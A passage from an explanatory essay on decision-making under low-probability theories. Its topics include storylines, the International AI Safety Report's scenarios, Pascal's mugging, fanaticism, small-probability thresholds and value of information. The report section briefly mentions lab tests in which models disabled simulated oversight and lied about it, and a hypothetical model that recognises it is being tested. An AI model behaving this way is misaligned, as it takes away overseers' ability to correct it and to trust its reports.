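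A planner who has the storyline but no probability would first ask what the earliest warning sign would be and how long the city would then have to act. The storyline begins with ice shelves breaking up, which satellites would show. That suggests a third option, a low wall on foundations strong enough to support a higher one. Suppose this costs $1.4 billion now and another $2.2 billion if the city has to raise the wall.

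If the warning always comes in time, the third option has the lowest expected cost for any probability between about 0.8% and 73%. If the warning comes too late in one case in five, the range narrows to about 1% to 14%. People who disagree widely about ice cliffs could still agree on this wall. The storyline helped because it described the warning signs, which a probability alone would not have done.

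But the planner still relies on an implicit probability. A city that builds the ordinary low wall is acting as if the storyline had less than about a 1% chance, even if no one has stated that number. The storyline would also be much less useful if the city had to make an irreversible choice today.

### How the International AI Safety Report presents disagreement

The closest thing to an IPCC assessment for AI is the International AI Safety Report, which governments requested at a summit in Britain in 2023. More than 100 experts contribute to it, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominate advisers. The second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), presents disagreement in several ways.

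The four scenarios for the pace of progress by 2030 come from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. In the first, progress stalls and AI still needs close human supervision. In the second, it slows and AI becomes a useful assistant. In the third, it continues and AI can do many professional tasks that take a person a month. In the fourth, it accelerates and AI matches or surpasses people at cognitive work. Each scenario includes a path that could lead to it and a historical comparison. The comparison for stalled progress is the speed of passenger aircraft, which rose quickly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off.

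Bengio and colleagues call all four scenarios plausible and give none of them a probability. They also give no central range, whereas the IPCC gives one and adds extreme cases to it. Because the four scenarios are equally long, a reader could easily assume that each has a 25% probability, which nobody has claimed. None of the scenarios includes a discontinuous takeoff. Even in the fastest, progress comes from continued exponential gains and major breakthroughs. Bengio and colleagues discuss sudden jumps only in particular skills, such as adding large numbers, where models abruptly did much better when people prompted them to work step by step.

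In a pilot study, forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median was 20% among experts in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters, a disagreement that reporting only the average of 14% would have hidden.

Improvements in software efficiency have cut the computing power needed for a given level of performance by an estimated factor of two to six each year. Over four years, that range widens to a factor of between 16 and about 1,300.

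Bengio and colleagues state that experts disagree about loss of control, in which AI systems escape human control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. Some experts consider it implausible, while others think it likely enough to deserve attention because it could be so severe. This description is accurate, but "some experts" could be 5% of the field or half of it. A government would learn more even from the flawed surveys of AI experts.

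The same chapter comes closer to a storyline when it explains what loss of control would require. An AI system would need the ability to undermine human control, a tendency to use that ability, and access to computers or other systems through which it could do harm. For each condition, Bengio and colleagues separate what researchers have seen from what they have not. In laboratory tests, for instance, models disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about it, but they could not yet work reliably on their own for long periods. Bengio and colleagues name the lack of detailed threat modelling as a gap in the evidence.

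The evidence behind the four scenarios ends in December 2025. Eleven months later, METR found that progress at Anthropic had sped up. This made the fourth scenario more plausible, but readers could not tell by how much from the four descriptions alone. An assessment without probabilities needs to state in advance which observations would favour each scenario.

### What an AI storyline would have to contain

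A useful storyline for a minority theory of AI would start from the present and reach the harm through steps that are each technically possible. It would mark which steps people have observed, which they have produced only in a laboratory, and which are conjecture. It would also give the size and timing of the effect, the early signs that the effect had begun, and the observations that would count against the storyline.

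A storyline about a sudden jump in capability might begin with a company discovering how to make a model learn lasting skills from its own work, which AI cannot do in the OECD's two slower scenarios. The method runs on chips the company already owns, so the company can use it without delay. One training run produces as much progress as ten years at the earlier rate. The company's safety tests were designed for weaker models, and the new model recognises that it is being tested, as existing models sometimes can. The company then gives the model access to its research computers. An early sign of this storyline would be a new method whose benefits grow as the company applies it to larger models. If the benefits shrank instead, the storyline would be much less plausible.

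A vivid, detailed story can seem more probable than a vague one, even though each added step makes it less probable. The IPCC reduced this problem by describing several routes to the same extra metre of sea-level rise. An AI storyline should likewise show whether the harm would still follow if one step happened differently. It should also include dates, like those that later allowed the AI Futures Project to grade *AI 2027*.

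Non-computable thought is much harder to turn into a storyline. Its defenders would have to name a task at which programs will keep failing and explain how that failure prevents a catastrophe. The strong version predicted failure at mathematical discovery, where AI succeeded in 2026, and the narrow version predicts no observable failure.

The IPCC included ice-cliff collapse in its storyline because conceptual studies gave medium evidence for the process, even though scientists disagreed about its speed and timing. Orch OR would have trouble at this first step. The case for long-lived quantum states in microtubules is much weaker because it depends on disputed calculations.

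## Deciding when a small credence dominates

Planners who agree on a credence still need a rule for acting on it. The standard rule is to choose the option with the highest *expected value*, which is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Under this rule, a theory that is almost certainly false can determine which option planners choose.

Suppose a government can spend $1 billion on a safeguard that will prevent $10 trillion of damage if a certain minority theory is true, and do nothing otherwise. At a credence of 0.1%, the expected saving is $10 billion, so the government should buy the safeguard, even though it will almost certainly prevent no damage. At a credence of one in a billion, the safeguard would still be worth buying if it prevented more than a billion billion dollars of damage, which is about ten thousand years of the world's present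 output. Philosophers who count the lives of all future generations often discuss larger stakes than this.

### Pascal's mugging

In *Pascal's mugging*, Bostrom (2009) imagines an unarmed mugger who asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him by magic with extra days of happy life. Pascal maximises expected value and values each extra happy day equally, however many he already has. If the mugger promises a thousand quadrillion days and Pascal's credence that he will deliver is one in ten quadrillion, the expected repayment is 100 happy days, which is probably worth more than the wallet. If Pascal lowers his credence, the mugger can compensate by promising more days.

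Pascal could reply that his credence in the mugger's promise should fall at least as fast as the promised reward grows. Hiller and Hasan, in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, suggest that he may discount the offer if keeping his wallet might, just as improbably, bring him many similar rewards. Ord and colleagues made a similar point about dropping a pencil. But Balfour (2021), in *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, describes a mugger who, without invoking magic, asks Pascal for a pint of beer and appeals to the tiny but real chance that an everyday action will affect the future of humanity.

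Beckstead and Thomas (2023) showed in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that the difficulty is not limited to expected value theory. A dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9%, then for one that gives a hundred years with 99.9% of that probability, and so on. Each exchange looks excellent, because the prize grows tenfold and the probability hardly changes. After about 700 exchanges the ticket has only an even chance of working, and after 50,000 the chance is less than one in a billion trillion.

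Any way of ranking such gambles has to go wrong somewhere:

- A *reckless* theory accepts every exchange, and so gives up a certain good for an almost non-existent chance of a bigger one.
- A *timid* theory refuses some exchange, and so passes up an unlimited gain to avoid a tiny loss of probability.
- A *non-transitive* theory approves each exchange but denies that the last ticket is better than the first.

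There is no fourth option, because if each ticket is better than the one before, and "better than" is transitive, the last ticket must be better than the first.

Each position has a serious problem. Someone with non-transitive preferences may pay a little for each of a series of trades and end up with what they started with. The St Petersburg game illustrates the problem with recklessness. A player tosses a coin until it lands heads and wins $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third and so on. Each possible result adds $1 to the expected value, so the total is infinite, although every prize is finite. A player who maximizes expected value would therefore exchange any prize she won, however large, for another game, and would even pay a fee to do so.

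Timidity is easiest to explain if value has a ceiling, so that extra happy lives add less and less value as the total grows. But then the right choice today can depend on how many happy people lived in ancient Egypt, because more happy lives in the past put the world closer to the ceiling.

### Wilkinson's defence of fanaticism

In philosophy, *fanaticism* is the view that any certain gain, however large, is worse than a tiny chance of a sufficiently larger one. Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* tests this view with a choice between two charities. With a $2,000 donation, one will certainly save a life from malaria. The other studies how to run minds on positronium, an exotic form of matter that will be common in the far future. This research will almost certainly fail, but it has a tiny chance of leading to infinitely many happy lives.

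Most people would choose the malaria charity. Wilkinson argues that to do so on principle, they must accept worse conclusions. They must refuse some of the devil's attractive exchanges, and either rank gambles with the same structure inconsistently or be absurdly sensitive to tiny differences in probability. Their choices will depend on remote events, such as those in ancient Egypt. Often they must also decline to prefer a gamble that they know they would prefer if they learned more, whatever they learned.

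Wilkinson adds that intuitions about small probabilities are unreliable. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100 as on evidence with a rate of 1 in a million. This weakens the intuitive case against fanaticism, but it also weakens the appeal of the devil's individual exchanges, which depends on an intuition about differences of 0.1%. Tarsney (2026) holds in *Small Probabilities and High Stakes* that reason permits a range of attitudes to extreme gambles and prohibits only the most sweeping versions of fanaticism and its opposite. That seems right, because every alternative has a drawback and people can reasonably disagree about which is worst.

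Fanaticism may itself be a minority theory that dominates. Beckstead and Thomas point out that someone unsure how to rank gambles might also weigh the competing rules by expected value. If that person has any credence in recklessness, they must act recklessly, because the stakes are always largest under the reckless rule.

### Ignoring very small probabilities

Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, argues that people should treat very small probabilities as zero, whatever the stakes, because those who always follow expected value will, in some situations, almost certainly end up poor and near death for no good purpose. Rethink Priorities' *an epistemic defense of rounding down* gives a different reason, which is that the evidence may be too coarse to determine a very small probability. As the example of the fifty unlikely events showed, even a long record may barely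 distinguish 0.1% from 1%.

It is difficult to decide how small a probability must be before it can be ignored. In the interview *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, Petra Kosonen recounts that the eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon chose 1 in 10,000 because that was the chance that a 56-year-old man would die on a given day, which sensible people ignore. The mathematician Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768 for a similar reason, and Émile Borel, also a mathematician, suggested one in a million. Monton's own threshold is 1 in 2 quadrillion, which is 200 billion times lower than Buffon's, though he allows people to choose different thresholds within reason.

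The rule also depends on how finely people divide the possibilities. A nuclear war this century may be fairly likely, but one that begins in a particular hour is very unlikely, so someone who considered each hour separately could ignore the whole risk. Pruss (2022), in *How to discount small probabilities*, gives a similar example in which a player receives a random whole number of dollars between −1 and some large number. If the maximum is 10,000, the average payout is almost $5,000, but each outcome has a probability below Buffon's threshold, so a player who ignored all such outcomes would have no reason to play.

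*Tail discounting* avoids this by ordering outcomes from worst to best and ignoring only a small share of the probability at each end. But Kosonen notes that a trader could get someone who follows this rule to pay for something they could have kept for free. According to Cibinel (2023), every precise version of the rule either gives fanatical answers or produces circular preferences.

Kosonen also considers a rule that ignores any small chance that one's own action will make the difference. An example is an asteroid approaching Earth, with 100,000 defence stations that each have a 1 in 20,000 chance of stopping it. Each station's chance is below Buffon's threshold, so under this rule none would fire, even if firing required only a small sacrifice. If they all fired, they would have a 99.3% chance of stopping the asteroid.

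### Are the AI credences small enough?

All the AI credences estimated above are larger than Buffon's threshold. A discontinuous takeoff has a credence of between 2% and 10%. The strong version of non-computable thought had a credence of 0.3% in the invented example, and Orch OR had one of between 0.04% and 0.1%. Even the smallest is four times Buffon's threshold and nearly a trillion times Monton's. Kosonen makes the same point about AI risk as a whole, citing Toby Ord's estimate of a 1 in 10 chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI within a century.

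The probability that matters for a decision is the chance that acting will change the outcome, which can be much smaller than the credence in the theory. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill suggested that $1 billion of well-aimed spending could plausibly be given at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing an AI catastrophe. That figure is below Buffon's threshold but above Condorcet's. If the effect is proportional to the money, a $10,000 donation has a 1 in 10 billion chance, far below both thresholds. A government that can fund a whole programme therefore has less reason to worry about fanaticism than a single donor, unless the donor sees the donation as part of a joint effort.

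Greaves and MacAskill also point out that drivers wear seat belts on a 500-mile journey, when the risk of death is about one in a million. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* replies that the lifetime risk of dying in a car crash is about 1 in 100, so drivers may wear seat belts as a general policy against a substantial risk. Wearing a seat belt also takes almost no effort, so the example doesn't show that people would make a large sacrifice for a one-in-a-million chance.

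The small numbers may also be artefacts of how researchers ask for them. titotal's *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* describes a survey of the public by the Forecasting Research Institute. Asked for a percentage, the median respondent gave a 2% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. When the researchers gave examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, and asked for odds of "1 in X", the median was 1 in 30 million, which is 600,000 times lower. The first answer is above Buffon's, Condorcet's and Borel's thresholds and the second is below all three, so a policy that used any of these thresholds would count or ignore the risk depending on how the question was asked.

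### Does an unsupported claim deserve 1%?

Chappell (2025), in *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out*, argues that being 99% sure of a low-stakes model doesn't show that the expected stakes are low. If the other 1% belongs to a model with enormous stakes, that model dominates unless another theory with equally large stakes points the other way.

Chappell applies this to the *time of perils* hypothesis that the risk of human extinction is high now but will soon fall and stay very low. Suppose the risk is 10% a century. If it stays there, humanity can expect to survive for about ten centuries, so preventing one catastrophe gains relatively little. If it soon falls to 0.001% a century, humanity can expect to survive for about 100,000 centuries. With a 1% credence in the second scenario, the overall expectation is about 1,010 centuries, and nearly all of it comes from that scenario, even though it is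 probably false.

The philosopher David Thorstad (2025) objects to how people use this reasoning. In *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*, he complains that defenders of an implausible claim often assign it a "nontrivial" probability instead of producing evidence for it. The conclusion then depends entirely on a number that nobody has justified. In the example above, a credence of one in a million instead of 1% would add only a tenth of a century.

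Thorstad points out that anyone can invent claims with high stakes. He imagines a future in which everyone is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols forever, and puts its probability below $10^{-100}$. Strong claims about the far future often exclude one another, so most must have low probabilities. At most a hundred mutually exclusive claims could have a probability of 1% each. The time of perils hypothesis also combines several claims: risk is high today, it will fall within a few centuries, it will fall by a factor of ten thousand or more, and it will then stay low for perhaps a million years. An argument becomes less probable with each independent small credence it relies on. If it needs four independent claims, each with a credence of 1%, its probability is one in a hundred million.

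Chappell replied that he had been explaining how expected value works, not trying to prove that the hypothesis deserves a credence of 1%. He accepts that people can give a claim a vanishingly small credence if they think the evidence warrants it, and he does so himself with Pascal's mugger. But he thinks confidently rejecting the time of perils hypothesis ignores model uncertainty. Someone who puts it at one in a million must be extremely sure that their reasons for doubting it contain no mistake, and Ord and colleagues showed how hard it is to be that sure of any argument.

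A person can expect a vast future without assigning an implausibly small extinction risk to any particular century. If the risk in century $N$ is about $1/N$, it is still 2% in the 50th century and 0.1% in the 1,000th. The chance of surviving to century $N$ also falls roughly as $1/N$, and over all centuries these chances add up to an infinite expected future. A reader called tobycrisford had answered the charge of overconfidence by arguing that giving 10% to an enormous future is overconfident too, since it seems to require a minute probability of extinction in each later century, but later withdrew the objection.

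Chappell is right that nobody can dismiss a high-stakes theory by calling it improbable, and Thorstad is right that a credence needs support before it goes into the calculation. Thorstad's criticism has little force against a discontinuous takeoff, because past technologies provide examples of jumps and the theory has a plausible mechanism. It would apply to an analyst who rounded Orch OR up from 0.04% to 1% to be cautious. titotal calls this error "humility bias", and imagines a friend who knows nothing about volcanoes and puts the chance of a giant eruption at Yellowstone in the next 50 years at 5% because anything lower would sound arrogant. The best scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000.

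### Theories that point in opposite directions

Chappell's exception matters when several minority theories bear on the same choice. Suppose a regulator is deciding whether to delay a powerful AI system. One theory, with a credence of 0.1%, implies that the delay would do 1,000 units of good by preventing a catastrophe. Another, with a credence of 0.05%, implies that the delay would do 3,000 units of harm, for instance by letting a less careful developer take the lead. The first theory adds 1 unit to the expected value of the delay and the second subtracts 1.5. A regulator who had heard only of the first theory would approve the delay, but would reject it after learning of the second.

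Two opposed theories cancel out only if credence times stakes is the same for both, so showing that an opposite theory exists is not enough. The regulator has to compare the evidence for the two. If both credences could be wrong by a factor of ten, the regulator can't reliably use expected value to determine even whether the delay is good or bad.

The same thing can happen with theories of consciousness. Orch OR implies that ordinary computers feel nothing, while some versions of panpsychism imply that they all feel something. A company that considered only Orch OR could justify ignoring the welfare of its AI systems, and one that considered only those versions of panpsychism could justify protecting even pocket calculators.

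### Thresholds for moral status

In 2023, Jeff Sebo and Robert Long argued that people should give some moral consideration to any being with a non-negligible chance of being conscious, and used one in a thousand as the threshold. They multiplied rough estimates of the probability that AI would meet the conditions various theories set for consciousness. Even with inputs they considered too sceptical, they found that some AI systems would probably cross the threshold by 2030.

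Their 0.1% threshold applies to the total probability that a being is conscious, so credences from different theories add up. The Digital Consciousness Model's estimate for the language models of 2024 is 8%, eighty times the threshold, but its 0.6% estimate for ELIZA is also above the threshold. Even without that model, a 0.2% credence in a single theory that attributes consciousness to every computer would put all computers above the threshold. The rule is more workable if "some consideration" can be very slight and grows with the probability. Otherwise, a system at 0.11% gets protection and one at 0.09% gets none.

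The philosopher Jonathan Birch proposes a method that admits or excludes a theory without weighting it by probability, so nobody has to defend a credence of 3% rather than 0.3%. In his 2024 book *The Edge of Sentience*, he asks whether a view lies within a *zone of reasonable disagreement*, meaning that informed people can reasonably hold it given the evidence. If such a view implies a realistic possibility that a being can suffer, he argues, policymakers should consider precautions, and the public should help decide which are proportionate.

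People would then argue about which theories belong in the zone. Orch OR has published experiments and qualified defenders, but it depends on quantum states that most physicists think cannot survive in the brain, so a panel could reasonably include or exclude it. Once a theory is inside, it has the same standing whether its credence is 0.1% or 30%. This helps in deciding what to discuss, but a policymaker with a limited budget will still have to decide which precautions come first.

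### Three policies and three theories

Another approach keeps probabilities but allows them to be imprecise. Instead of a single credence, a decision-maker can use a set of them, such as all those from 2% to 10%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists imprecise probabilities among four major challenges to the standard theory of rational choice.

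*Maximin expected utility* selects the policy whose lowest expected value over the whole set is highest. *Minimax regret* compares each policy with the best one available under each theory, and selects the policy whose largest shortfall is smallest.

The table applies both rules to three invented policies. A developer can carry on as before, add safeguards at each stage of development, or pause. The values are in arbitrary units. The credence in a sudden jump is between 2% and 10%, the credence in a limit that keeps AI weak is 1%, and the rest is credence in smooth progress.

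| Policy | Smooth progress | Sudden jump | AI stays weak | Expected value, jump at 2% | Expected value, jump at 10% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 100 | −900 | 30 | 79.3 | −0.7 | 880 |
| Add safeguards | 80 | −200 | 20 | 73.8 | 51.4 | 180 |
| Pause | 10 | −20 | 0 | 9.3 | 6.9 | 90 |

With a credence of exactly 2%, carrying on has the highest expected value. Safeguards become the better choice at about 2.8%, and a pause only at about 28%. Under maximin expected utility, safeguards are the best choice because their lowest expected value is 51.4, compared with 6.9 for a pause and −0.7 for carrying on.

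Minimax regret leads to a pause. If a jump happens, a developer who paused loses 20, while one who carried on loses 900, a regret of 880. The rule ignores credences, so it would still lead to a pause if the chance of a jump were one in a billion. That is a serious fault for minority theories, because any theory included in the table can determine the decision. A better version calculates expected regret for every credence in the set. The largest expected regret is then 52.1 for carrying on, 5.5 for safeguards and 70 for a pause, so this version leads to safeguards, as does maximin expected utility.

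Maximin expected utility has faults too. *Knightian uncertainty* objects that it doesn't ensure a tolerable result in the worst case. Here the rule recommends safeguards, which still lose 200 units if a jump occurs. It uses the most pessimistic credence in the range, but it still maximizes expected value at that credence, so it can accept a risk of a very bad outcome.

*Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp*, by the philosopher Adam Elga, illustrates a different problem with two bets. The first loses $10 if some claim is true and wins $15 if it is false, and the second does the reverse. Together they guarantee a gain of $5. But for someone whose credence in the claim ranges from 10% to 80%, the first bet has an expected loss of $5 at 80%, and the second has an expected loss of $7.50 at 10%. If the bets come one at a time, a person who follows maximin may refuse both and miss the guaranteed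 $5. A government that judged each safeguard separately could make the same mistake, so it should compare whole packages of policies.

All these rules also assume that the table is correct and complete. Grossi (2025) argues in *What are the odds?* that any estimate of AI existential risk suffers from *option uncertainty* and *state-space uncertainty*. In decision theory, option uncertainty is doubt about what an action would lead to in a given state of the world, and state-space uncertainty is doubt about whether the list of possible states is complete. A table can also leave out a good policy. The low wall with strong foundations was the best choice in the sea-level example, but a table that listed only high walls and ordinary low ones would have left it out.

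### Limiting how far one argument can go

In a 2014 essay, Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, recommended another kind of protection, called *cluster thinking*. It involves considering a decision from several perspectives and limiting how much any one of them can affect it, with tighter limits on the less reliable ones. *Sequence thinking*, by contrast, combines all of a person's beliefs into one chain of reasoning, so a single huge number can determine the answer.

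For example, suppose a project gets +1,000 from a calculation that relies on a minority theory, −2 from the record of similar projects, −3 from expert opinion and −1 from common sense. Adding the scores gives +994. If no perspective may contribute more than 5 points either way, the total is −1 and the project fails.

Karnofsky had given a statistical reason for something like this in 2011. Suppose most projects have a true value near zero, with a standard deviation $\sigma_0$, and an estimate $x$ of one project's value has an error with standard deviation $\sigma_e$. If both follow the normal distribution, the best guess at the true value is

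$$x \cdot \frac{\sigma_0^2}{\sigma_0^2 + \sigma_e^2}.$$

If $\sigma_0$ is 1, an estimate of 10 with an error of 3 shrinks to 1, but an estimate of 1,000 with an error of 1,000 shrinks to 0.001. The smaller estimate ends up higher because it is better supported. This is also a reply to Pascal's mugger, whose promises get larger without getting any more reliable.

The formula depends heavily on the normal distribution, which makes very large values almost impossible. If a few projects really are a thousand times better than the rest, as some medical discoveries have been, the estimate should shrink much less. A fixed limit on each argument's weight also makes the decision timid in Beckstead and Thomas's sense, because a danger to a million people and a danger to everyone could both reach the limit. Cluster thinking is most useful when a surprising conclusion depends on a single calculation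 that nobody has checked. Separate lines of evidence for the same conclusion should be able to move the decision further together than any of them could alone.

### When to pay for a test

Often the best response to an improbable theory is to test it before acting. The *value of information* is the expected gain from learning something before a decision. If $a$ stands for an action, $y$ for a possible test result and $U$ for the value of the outcome, it is

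$$\text{VOI} = \sum_y P(y)\,\max_a E[U \mid a, y] \;-\; \max_a E[U \mid a].$$

The first term is the expected value of choosing after seeing the test's result, and the second is the expected value of choosing now. The test is worth running if the difference is greater than the test's cost.

Suppose a theory with a credence of 1% implies $500 billion of damage unless the government buys a safeguard for $10 billion. The expected damage is $5 billion, so the government should not buy the safeguard yet. A test that costs $20 million gives a positive result 90% of the time if the theory is true and 5% of the time if it is false.

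A positive result has a 5.85% chance of occurring and raises the credence to 15.4%. The expected damage is then $77 billion, so the government should buy the safeguard. After a negative result, the credence falls to 0.1% and the government does nothing. With the test, the expected cost of safeguards is $585 million and the expected damage from missed cases is $500 million, a total of about $1.1 billion. The test therefore reduces the expected cost by $3.9 billion, nearly two hundred times its price, even though five out of six positive results are false alarms.

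Information is worth nothing if no result would change the decision. If the same test gave a false alarm 50% of the time, a positive result would raise the credence only to 1.8%. The expected damage would be $8.9 billion, still less than the cost of the safeguard, so the government would not buy it whatever the result. Most of the experiments on Orch OR have this weakness, with likelihood ratios of about 1.5. The original test is also useless if the starting credence is below about 0.11%, because even a positive result would not justify the safeguard. It is useless above about 16% too, because the government should then buy the safeguard even after a negative result.

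A test may also come too late to inform the decision. If the first clear evidence of a sudden jump in AI capability is the jump itself, the government has to decide on safeguards before it has that evidence. Tests of a possible early sign, such as whether a new training method brings larger gains in larger models, are more useful because they leave time to act.

### Why a field should fund theories it doubts

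Individual researchers usually prefer to work on the theory they think is true. The philosopher Philip Kitcher pointed out in 1990 that this can be bad for the field. If everyone works on the leading theory, the last few researchers to join add very little, and they could add much more by working on a neglected rival.

Suppose a field has 100 researchers and two theories, with credences of 95% and 5%. If a theory is true, $n$ researchers working on it have an $n/(n+10)$ chance of establishing it, so ten researchers have an even chance. Putting all 100 on the leading theory gives the field an 86.4% chance of finding the truth. The best division puts about 88 on the leading theory and 12 on its rival, for a chance of 88.0%. The rival's share of the researchers should therefore be more than twice its credence.

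In a small field, a rival theory with a credence of 1% should get about one researcher, and one with a credence of 0.1% should get none. But a field of 2,000 should put about 52 people on a theory with a credence of 0.1%, because the leading theory already has so many researchers that one more hardly helps. Kitcher noted that ambition can lead to a sensible division of researchers, since a scientist who wants credit for a discovery has a reason to leave a crowded theory for a less popular one, even one she thinks is less likely to be true.

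The philosopher Kevin Zollman found another reason to support dissenters. In his computer simulations, scientists repeatedly choose between two methods, use the one that currently seems better, and share their results. If everyone sees everyone else's results, unlucky early results can persuade the whole community to drop the better method, and then nobody collects the evidence that would correct the mistake. Communities that share less take longer to agree but more often settle on the better method.

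Zollman's historical example was the theory that bacteria cause stomach ulcers. In 1954 the American doctor Eddy Palmer examined stomach samples from more than a thousand patients and found no bacteria, and most researchers dropped the idea until Warren and Marshall revived it. Later simulations by Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor found that limited communication helps only when the two methods are hard to tell apart, so its benefits aren't a general reason for scientists to keep their results to themselves. Paying a few people to keep working on an unpopular theory also protects against dropping a correct theory too early, without withholding results from other scientists.

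Kitcher's calculation assumes that more work on a true theory makes it more likely that someone will establish it. This assumption is plausible for Orch OR, since an experiment could measure how long the relevant quantum states last in microtubules, and a very short time would refute the theory. But no experiment could settle the narrow version of non-computable thought, so the assumption isn't plausible there.
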